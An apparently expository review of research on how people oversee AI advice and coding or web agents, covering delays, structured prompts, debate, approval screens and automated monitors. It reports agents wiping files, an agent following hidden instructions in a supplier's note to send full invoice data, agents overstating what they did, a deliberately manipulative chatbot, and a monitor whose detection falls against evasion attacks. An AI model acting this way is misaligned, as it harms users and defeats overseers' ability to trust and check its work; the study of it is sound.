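Answering before seeing the advice did not protect people enough, since those who saw plain advice still gave up their own answer for a wrong one 56% of the time. The reminder added the least time and was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following correct advice and following wrong advice. The implied answer took much longer to use. It reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, although that drop was not statistically significant.

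The bean estimates show the problem more clearly. People who received only an implied answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw it plainly. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. If not moving counts as rejecting the advice, *c* fell from about 1.19 to 0.31, meaning that people were much readier to reject advice, while d′ hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.26, meaning that they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

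People had to spend some of the extra time finishing the calculation to find out what the model was recommending, and some may have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. A plain ten-second pause might therefore have a different effect. The reminder also did not significantly improve the balance for the bean estimates, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. Each person answered only four questions, too few to show whether that would happen.

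On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice. This could mean that people used the time to justify a mistake, or equally that the wrong advice contained a convincing argument.

### Whether a feeling fades during the wait

None of these experiments shows that a delay works by letting a feeling fade. In Buçinca and colleagues' wait condition, people had not yet seen the AI's suggestion, so they had no reaction to it that could fade. The same is true of waiting for a slow algorithm to answer. Rastogi and colleagues' participants saw the AI's prediction throughout, but the researchers did not measure feelings. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that participants used the time to study the facts about each student.

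A pause may also be too short to help. Skin conductance starts to respond one to three seconds after an event, so a three-second pause could end while the developer's arousal is still rising. A 30-second pause seems better suited to a brief reaction to the command itself, and is unlikely to remove a bad mood, which can last all afternoon.

Even then, a fading feeling would not always improve the decision. If a friendly message has put the developer at ease, losing that ease would help. But if the word "delete" has caused justified alarm, a pause could weaken the reaction that might have prevented the mistake. A delay that worked only by calming people might therefore reduce wrong refusals but increase wrong approvals.

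Researchers could test whether a delay works by letting the emotional reaction fade or by giving people more time to think. Everyone would read a command and then wait 20 seconds, with the command hidden from half of them during the wait. Electrodes on the face could record the reaction before and after the wait. If the delay works because the reaction fades, it should change decisions in both groups, and most among people whose reaction weakened most. If people need the time to examine the command, the delay should mainly help those who can still see it. People can keep thinking about a hidden command, so a small benefit in that group would be hard to interpret.

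Cooling-off periods in consumer law are a looser comparison. They typically give a buyer days to cancel a purchase. In that time the buyer's excitement may pass, but the buyer can also read the contract or find a better price, so many cancellations alone would not show that feelings had changed. The buyer can also undo the purchase, whereas a developer who waits ten seconds and then approves a permanent deletion can't undo it. Keeping deleted files for a day would be closer to a cooling-off period, because the developer could restore a file after discovering the mistake.

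## Whether structured prompts make reviewers think

A developer who has to wait ten seconds before approving a command can spend the time thinking about something else. A structured prompt asks the developer for something specific, such as a reason for approving or a list of what could go wrong. This is meant to make the developer look at the evidence, but they can still type "looks fine" without doing so.

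The table shows how five kinds of prompt might apply to the delete command.

| Prompt | What the developer does | What it is meant to interrupt | How to get past it without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a reason | Types why the deletion is safe | Clicking with no reason in mind | Type "routine clean-up" |
| List what could be wrong | Names a way the deletion could do harm | Taking a feeling of ease as a sign of safety | Name the same harm every time |
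| Complete a checklist | Confirms the folder's location and that a backup exists | Stopping at a first impression | Tick every box |
| Finish a partial explanation | Sees some of the agent's reasoning and works out the rest | Accepting a conclusion because a tidy explanation comes with it | Ignore the explanation |
| Debate the AI | Says what should happen to the folder, then discusses any disagreement | Accepting or refusing the AI's view as a whole | Give in at the first reply |

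Any of these prompts might work just by making the developer read the command. That would help someone who approves out of habit as much as someone who approves because the command feels right, so a prompt's success doesn't show whether habit or feeling caused the mistakes.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside their work, so people can catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the language model GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

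Participants rated how ready the output was, answered their group's prompt, then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to pick at least one step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both prompts, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". The researchers counted feedback that accepted a faulty output as overreliance.

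The assumptions group overrelied least and the what-if group most, and the difference between them was significant. Neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively, but the evidence for this is a comparison with the what-if prompt, which may have increased overreliance.

A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate. Adjusted accuracy was 33% in the assumptions group, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% in the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues call this consistent with their main result. The second analysis may have accidentally counted right judgements as wrong and wrong ones as right. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives 67%,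 58%, 48% and 42%, which puts the groups in the same order as the main result. A swap would also explain why people look more accurate on faulty outputs in the adjusted analysis but less accurate on them in the unadjusted figures.

That is only a guess, and the paper's significance tests don't settle the matter. The reported *p*-value for the assumptions prompt versus no prompt is 0.002 in one test and 0.33 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow six comparisons, so even a strict correction would raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, it is unclear whether the assumptions prompt was better or worse than no prompt.

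Everyone had to write feedback, and good feedback could earn a bonus, so even the "Proceed" group did much more than click, which could have hidden a benefit of the prompts. On the other hand, the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, yet 60 people finished in the "Proceed" group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least patient people gave up on the assumptions prompt, the more patient people who remained would make the prompt look more effective than it was.

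Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. Five had gone straight to the draft, and the prompts led people to open steps of the plan they had skipped and return to the source material. One person didn't know where to start checking until the question led them to look for an assumption. They found that the plan relied on information that wasn't in the source. In the main experiment, the suggested answers could also have shown people where to look, since GPT-4o wrote them for each step.

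The what-if question is less useful for finding a fault. A developer who asks what would happen if a command deleted the wrong folder will realize that work would be lost, but won't learn whether the folder is the wrong one. Asking why the AI might be wrong, sometimes called considering the opposite, is more direct. Ghosh and colleagues credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that this question reduces overreliance, but that experiment did not test it. It tested having people wait for the AI's answer, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the AI's answer.

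Participants rated the two prompts combined as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Having to write a reply

Writing a reason takes more effort than clicking, and the effort might expose a gap in the reviewer's thinking. But the reviewer might also just justify a choice they have already made, which is how Zajonc claimed people mostly use information about their options.

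*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared a warning that people could dismiss with one that required a written reply. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to try a manipulative tactic at ten fixed points. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than a nearby alternative. For some participants, when a separate AI model detected a tactic, an animated dog beside the chat barked and a message named the suspected tactic.

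People who saw no warnings complied with 71.7% of the chatbot's steered suggestions. Compliance was significantly lower, at 53.7%, among people who could dismiss the warning. It was 63.0% among those who had to reply to the warning, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. There was no sign that writing a reply helped, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that requiring one made the warning less effective.

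The replies may have become a chore, since the chatbot tried ten tactics in one session. The detector matched the planned schedule of tactics only about 80% of the time, so users probably had to write some replies about harmless messages. Reviewers who repeatedly have to defend a harmless choice have good reason to stop taking the question seriously.

Lower compliance isn't always an improvement in this experiment. When the chatbot used flattery, it complimented the user and then made an ordinary suggestion, which could have been a good one. People complied with 77.0% of these suggestions, the highest rate for any tactic, and flagged only 4.0% of the flattering messages as manipulative. Either the pleasant feeling from the compliment or the quality of the suggestion might explain these results.

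The dismissible warning reduced compliance but did not make people significantly better at reporting manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. The bark may have briefly alarmed people and made them wary, or the message may have given them a reason to doubt the suggestion, even if they did not report it. Either would differ from the careful reflection that the written reply was supposed to produce.

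A question may still help if it replaces a statement by the AI instead of giving the reviewer another task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and co-authors in which an AI presented its assessments as questions. People judged the logic of claims better with the questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback.

### Debating the AI

Debate requires the most effort from a reviewer. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), 153 people who had been admitted to graduate programmes predicted whether four applicants would be accepted. Some worked alone. Others made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and how much each fact about the applicant had contributed to it, and could then change their answer.

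In the debate version, people first scored each fact themselves, for example by deciding that an applicant's grades lowered the chance of admission by five percentage points. They then saw the AI's scores and discussed the differences with a chatbot, which drew its evidence from the prediction model and its training data.

The AI could also change its mind. After each argument, it calculated a new score for the disputed fact:

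new AI score = [(1 − *U*) × AI's score + *S* × person's score] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points and the person estimates that they subtract 5. If *U* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.6, the two estimates count equally and the AI's estimate changes to +4.

A language model rated the strength of each argument on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence. An articulate person could therefore get the AI to agree with a mistaken view, and that agreement would be no better evidence for the view than flattery.

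| | Ordinary explanation | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong AI advice accepted | 65% | 47% |
| Correct AI advice rejected | 29% | 32% |

All of these differences were significant except the last. Debate reduced overreliance without a detectable increase in underreliance, so people did more than become suspicious of the AI. But it produced only about one extra correct decision in every 13 or 14. At roughly 200 seconds per decision, each extra correct decision took about 45 minutes of work.

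The size of the gain also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Ma and colleagues chose hard cases on which the AI was right about half the time, although it was right on 80% of test cases overall. If people had made the same two kinds of error at the same rates with an AI that was right 80% of the time, debate would have improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Ma and colleagues caution that the benefit may not extend to better-performing AI.

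Debate may have worked mainly by getting people to stick to their own views. With debate, the median participant moved only 8.5% of the way from their first prediction to the AI's, compared with 53.8% with the ordinary explanation. Ignoring an AI that is wrong half the time reduces accuracy little. People who worked alone took a median of 23 seconds, and their accuracy was not significantly lower than that of people who debated for four minutes.

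Scoring each fact first could explain part of the effect, since it probably made people more committed to their view or helped them form a better one. The experiment had no group that scored the facts and then saw the AI's scores without a debate.

Some evidence suggests that people examined the AI's reasoning. The model had learned from its training data to favour American applicants and mark down Asian ones, and 15 of the 48 people in the debate group identified bias in its responses. Participants also learned facts from the chatbot, such as how an applicant's grades compared with everyone else's.

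People trusted the debating AI less than the one that gave ordinary explanations (4.5 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale), and those who used it were less satisfied than people who worked alone. The lower trust could be a reaction to being contradicted or a fair response to the faults they found. The researchers measured trust after the session, so their data can't show whether it fell before or after people found the faults. People also took longer to decide, but this doesn't prove they thought more deeply, because they spent some of the time reading and typing messages.

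### Checklists and a failure in psychiatry

Doctors used structured prompts long before AI tools gave them advice, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist with a memory aid that improved medical students' diagnostic decisions in written cases. It also describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which learning about thinking errors and how to counter them helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children more accurately. However, Sherbino found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases.

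The bipolar disorder trial used cases written to test for particular errors, so people who had just learned about those errors may have recognised the traps. A working doctor doesn't know which trap, if any, a patient's case contains. A checklist has the advantage of being in view when the person decides, but it helps only if it lists the fault that is present. It may suit dangerous commands better than difficult diagnoses, because a command can go wrong in a limited number of familiar ways, such as deleting the wrong folder. People would still have to keep reading it carefully when they tick it a hundred times a day.

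In a 2026 study by Shrika Vejandla and co-authors, described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. This is the clearest failure with AI advice, and the study had 373 participants, more than any of the three prompt experiments above. The interventions failed particularly among people low in need for cognition, who tend to dislike effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues' interventions also did less for such people.

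Like a delay, a prompt does little to help a reviewer who has no useful evidence. A written case may contain nothing that settles whether a patient will become violent, so the reviewer can think hard about it and still have no grounds for rejecting the AI's recommendation.

Bias is also hard to see in a single decision. If an AI recommends harsher action for one group of patients than for another, each recommendation may look reasonable until someone compares similar cases from both groups. Prompting reviewers to give a reason in one case encourages them to defend that decision. A reviewer who shares the AI's bias may reach the same answer even after careful thought.

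### When checking costs more than it returns

A partial explanation leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that the person has to supply it. Sander de Jong and co-authors tested partial explanations in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the results, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw complete solutions.

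The complete solutions protected people better than the partial ones, which suggests that the effort of thinking wasn't what protected them. A complete solution may be better because it is easier to check. A person can look through the visible steps for one that doesn't follow, but has to work out any missing steps before finding the mistake, and may decide that this is too much trouble.

Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain, and skip the check when it doesn't seem worthwhile. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos's five studies, with 731 participants in total, only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. This may be why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. A list of the factors behind a loan recommendation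 shows the reviewer what the AI considered, but the reviewer still has to assess the applicant to find out whether the recommendation is right.

On this account, a compulsory prompt can waste time without changing anything. Suppose one command in 50 is harmful and repairing the damage takes ten minutes. The expected loss is 12 seconds per command, so a 30-second check isn't worthwhile. Requiring the developer to type a reason adds ten seconds but doesn't shorten the check, so the developer types something and approves the command without checking it. But if the developer completes most of the check by answering the prompt, and the rest takes only five seconds, the developer should finish it.

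On an emotional account, developers approve commands because they feel at ease. A prompt should then help when it draws their attention away from that feeling, even if it doesn't make checking easier. It should help most with commands that come with warm, reassuring messages. Paying developers to catch mistakes should make little difference unless the money makes them nervous, whereas on the cost account it should lead them to check more.

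Most of the evidence from prompts fits the explanation that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. Complete solutions worked better than partial ones. The assumptions prompt, which offered ready-made answers, worked better than the what-if prompt, which made people imagine consequences. Requiring a reply to a warning had no detectable benefit over letting people dismiss it. Debate is harder to fit to this explanation because people had to make the effort whether or not they thought it worthwhile.

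None of these experiments changed how people felt about an output while keeping it equally easy to check, so they aren't evidence against the emotional account. Both accounts could also be right. People rarely know how likely an AI is to be wrong, and may judge that likelihood by how the output makes them feel. A developer reassured by a friendly message would then think checking is of little use and skip it, which would look like saving effort. If so, telling developers how often such commands have caused damage should make the friendly message less influential.

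### Prompts about the feeling itself

All the prompts above ask about the output or the AI. A prompt could instead ask developers what they feel about a command, or where that feeling comes from, so that they can set the feeling aside if the command didn't cause it. This prompt would target the step where a person treats a feeling as information.

If reviewers discount bad moods but not good ones, as Schwarz and Clore's participants did, asking them where a feeling came from would mostly correct refusals caused by irritation or gloom, and would do little about approvals caused by contentment.

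Like a delay, the question could also weaken justified unease if the developer attributes it to nerves. Asking the developer only to name the unease, not explain it, might reduce this risk, but it would also give them less reason to set aside an irrelevant feeling.

None of the AI experiments in this section asked people to name a feeling or its source, so they don't show whether such a prompt would improve AI review. The closest was an advance briefing that Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave to two of their groups. It explained the chatbot's five tactics, including flattery and claims to have human feelings, and people in one of the groups also had to write a manipulative message themselves. Neither version significantly reduced compliance, although the groups were small enough that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The briefing taught people what the chatbot might do but didn't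 ask them to notice their own reactions as they decided.

Research on misinformation is more relevant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies by Gordon Pennycook and co-authors, with 7,286 participants in total, that taught people to resist emotional manipulation. The training made people better at recognising manipulation, but it made them better at telling true claims from false ones only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Something similar may hold for commands, since a developer can recognise that a message is soothing and still not know whether the deletion is safe. A question about the feeling would probably need to be paired with one about the command, such as which folder it will delete.

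## Whether a better approval screen reduces errors

Asking a developer which folder a command will delete helps only if the developer can find out. A better approval screen could name the folder, list its files and show whether a backup exists, so that a developer who looked for only two seconds would still see the important facts.

Making commands easier to check should mainly help developers who skip checks to save effort or can't tell what a command does. It should do little to reduce approvals that come from habit or a good feeling.

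### Commands without their effects

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a working attack. Agents had overwritten source code, wiped entire drives and leaked passwords. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent.

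Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. A few cases involved both problems.

When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file, it requested approval for a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script's only effect was to change one line. A short command can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so a developer could read the whole prompt and still not know what the command would do.

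A better prompt could have directly helped in at most those 31 cases, or 11% of the total. In the other cases involving review, the user saw no prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to turn them off. If so, better prompts might also result in fewer people doing that. This is plausible, but public reports can't establish why people changed a setting. They also over-represent dramatic losses and leave out the cases where people judged correctly despite a poor prompt.

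The researchers' own remedy, a system called YoloFS, moves most of the review to the end of the agent's work. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Before deciding, the user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and can discard the changes. YoloFS interrupts earlier only for irreversible actions, such as reading a secret key.

In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This result doesn't show that users would catch harmful changes, since a tired developer could skim a long list of changes as easily as a prompt. But the developer would at least be reviewing the command's actual effects rather than predicting them.

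### Skimming, plans and passing tests

Showing more information also helps only if developers use it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When it had finished, many used shortcuts to avoid reading all the code.

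Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This may be one reason Claude Code users reject plans much more often than commands. Others accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers who knew little about a subject tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit".

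These shortcuts are partly reasonable. A passing test is good evidence if someone who understands the task wrote it. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so the test passes even though the code is wrong. A plan is weaker evidence, because an agent can describe one approach and carry out another. One developer estimated that an agent's account of its own reasons was wrong about 10% of the time.

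Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. This behaviour is more consistent with saving effort and justified trust than with habit. Still, code can "look legit" either because a developer recognises a sound pattern or because neat code is pleasant to read.

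An experiment suggests how these shortcuts fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect, which produced no error message or failed check. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and when they missed one, they were often highly confident.

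Some people ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. Others had the evidence but misread it. A screen that highlights what the tests leave out might help the first group, but the second would also need help interpreting the evidence.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded people's gaze and pulse, but pulse can change with mental effort as well as emotion. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. A visible failure may also prompt more checking by surprising people as well as informing them.

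### Four versions of an approval prompt

The most direct test of approval screens concerns actions that look harmless on their own. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

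Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions after two practice trials, 960 in all. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Some broke them openly, for example by sending data to a forbidden recipient, and others only in combination with earlier steps.

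The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a consequence statement. In the invoice example, the reviewer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. The screen did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instructions.

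| | Conventional prompt | Exact details | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
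| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen led to 37 fewer unsafe approvals than the first, and adding the full log had already reduced them by 27.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit for a real user. The first two screens did not show the user's instructions, so the volunteers may not have known what the user had forbidden. At work, the reviewer is often the person who gave the instructions and may remember them.

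### Better judgement or more refusals

The last two rows of the table come from applying the earlier formulas for d′ and *c* to the pooled counts, with refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of legitimate ones as false alarms. With the conventional prompt, *H* is 54/120 (45.0%) and *F* is 10/120 (8.3%), which gives:

d′ = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

c = −½(−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

With the consequence statement, *H* is 91/120 (75.8%) and *F* is 17/120 (14.2%):

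d′ = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.77

c = −½(0.701 − 1.073) = 0.19

So people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also more willing to refuse. They caught 91 of the unsafe requests and refused 17 of the legitimate ones. If they had only become more willing to refuse, with d′ still at 1.26, catching 91 unsafe requests would have meant refusing about 35 legitimate ones.

The change in readiness is better established than the gain in discrimination. If every decision were independent, the rough 95% intervals would be −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in d′ and 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in *c*. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions and those are unlikely to be independent of one another. The rise in d′ is less likely to be due to chance because it was steady from screen to screen, but a larger study would have to confirm the gain.

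Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so a tendency to approve led to many errors. If only five requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement would prevent about 1.5 unsafe approvals. It would also cause 58 more refusals of legitimate requests, or about 38 for each unsafe approval prevented. That may be worthwhile if an unsafe request could leak a company's accounts, but may not be if the worst outcome is ten minutes of repairs.

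### The same facts in a better order

The last two screens contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising the evidence. People approved 29 unsafe requests with the consequence statement and 39 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a difference of 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the experiment doesn't establish that the statement prevents more unsafe approvals than the log.

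The researchers did not preregister their analysis (publicly commit to it in advance), and they describe the results as exploratory. They also found no clear difference in approvals of legitimate requests or in comprehension, but the statement saved about five seconds per decision, with an interval that just excludes zero.

People who read the log took longest but approved more unsafe requests than those who read the statement, which counts against the idea that a better screen works just by slowing people down. The result fits the explanation that people weigh the effort of checking, since the statement partly connected the events for them. It also fits the simpler explanation that people tried equally hard with both screens and some failed to connect the events.

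The statement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. A one-sentence statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, but 30 decisions are too few to be sure.

The experiment did not measure feelings or test whether people stop reading the screens after repeated use, and sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Participants rated both detailed screens as much more demanding than the conventional prompt (43 and 44, compared with 27, on a standard workload questionnaire). A developer who saw the consequence statement dozens of times a day might stop reading it. Varying the appearance of app permission prompts slowed this decline in attention, but varying the statement's appearance would not make it less work to read.

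### Whether the statement can be wrong

The volunteers always saw true statements. At work, software would have to write the statements, and if one were false or missing, a reviewer who relied on them could be worse off than one who never had them.

Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the software separately. Their monitor records which files an agent reads and writes, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent builds a new file from three others, the monitor treats the new file as possibly containing data from all three. Of 120 test cases with a violation, it detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence in six. In 120 legitimate cases, it raised five false alarms and reported insufficient evidence in two.

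For violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor's detection rate fell from 86% to 75% against attacks designed to evade it, and to 64% when some of the records were missing. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice when a statement is wrong or incomplete, since they might believe it.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When the researchers used it this way with two agents, unsafe actions fell from 52 to six in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to seven on the other. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. These rates aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' decisions, because the test cases differed. But they suggest leaving clear violations to software and asking people about cases with incomplete evidence or ambiguous instructions. Reviewers would then see fewer prompts, and a larger share would deserve attention.

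### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that searches the web and reports an answer. The agent provides a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

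In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price instead of finding it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the trace tiring to review because it was so long and repetitive.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is another example of the plan shortcut, which can mislead people because the agent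 may carry out a step badly even when the series of steps is sensible.

For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant step. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

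| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors faster with the new display, though the interval for this difference includes zero. They did not catch more errors. The reported averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

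The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so feeling unsure was some sign of a mistake. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases, so a reviewer who rechecks answers when unsure would have lost a useful signal. However, each average for wrong acceptances is based on just 11 judgements, and the interval for the difference between those two averages barely excludes zero.

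Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The researchers had prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. A row of green ticks may make people feel that all is well, but people may also be confident simply because they believe the claims the ticks represent. Showing the same claims as plain grey text would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the information and remove most of the reassuring appearance.

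In the approval-screen experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the consequence statements than with the log. One likely reason is that the statements were true and did not depend on the agent's account. A summary that repeats the agent's mistakes more neatly gives the reviewer no independent evidence.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some screens are hard to review because a third party designed them to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) studied people overseeing an agent that clicks through websites for a user. They built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a message meant to shame people out of refusing an offer. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks alone and oversaw the agent Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They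 could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation on average 72% of the time when alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its detailed results show an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

The agent accounts for some of the improvement. In earlier tests without an overseer, Operator had avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when overseeing the agent. They still accepted the manipulative option nearly half the time when the agent paused at the right moment.

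People often stopped a task without recognising the manipulation, because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but Tang and colleagues could not measure how often people would also stop a task on an honest website, because every website in the study contained a manipulative design. Overseeing the agent may have made people more cautious without making them better at recognising manipulation.

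Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Some looked only at the product the agent had chosen and ignored the alternatives. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and later realised that they might be too small. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when overseeing, compared with 59% when working alone. That gap is small, and the agent may have skipped some manipulative designs before people could see them.

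The designs that most clearly appealed to emotion rarely worked. Everyone resisted the false deadlines and the shaming, and 83% of people working alone resisted emotional wording or images. Far fewer avoided the designs that hid information (20%), pushed them to disclose personal data (25%) or relied on pre-ticked boxes (33%). Each figure is based on only 10 to 12 people, and their use of fictional personal details probably weakened any emotional pressure. Still, these results suggest that revealing hidden information would prevent more errors on such websites than protecting people from emotional appeals.

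### Blurring, greyscale and plainer screens

Blurring and greyscale are meant to reduce the emotional reaction itself, for example when a content moderator checks an AI system's decisions about violent photographs. Greyscale makes blood less vivid but leaves shapes intact, while blurring can hide details the moderator needs. A moderator could start with a blurred image and reveal only the part needed for the decision.

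Reducing distress is a good reason to use these displays even if decisions don't improve, because moderators may see many such images every day. But less distress doesn't imply better judgement. Moderators may need colour to tell, for example, whether a stain is blood or mud. Revealing parts of an image also takes time, so a moderator with a quota may decide from the blurred version instead. Moderators who are less upset might also leave more harmful images online. A fair test would therefore measure distress, speed, how many harmful images moderators miss and how many harmless ones they remove.

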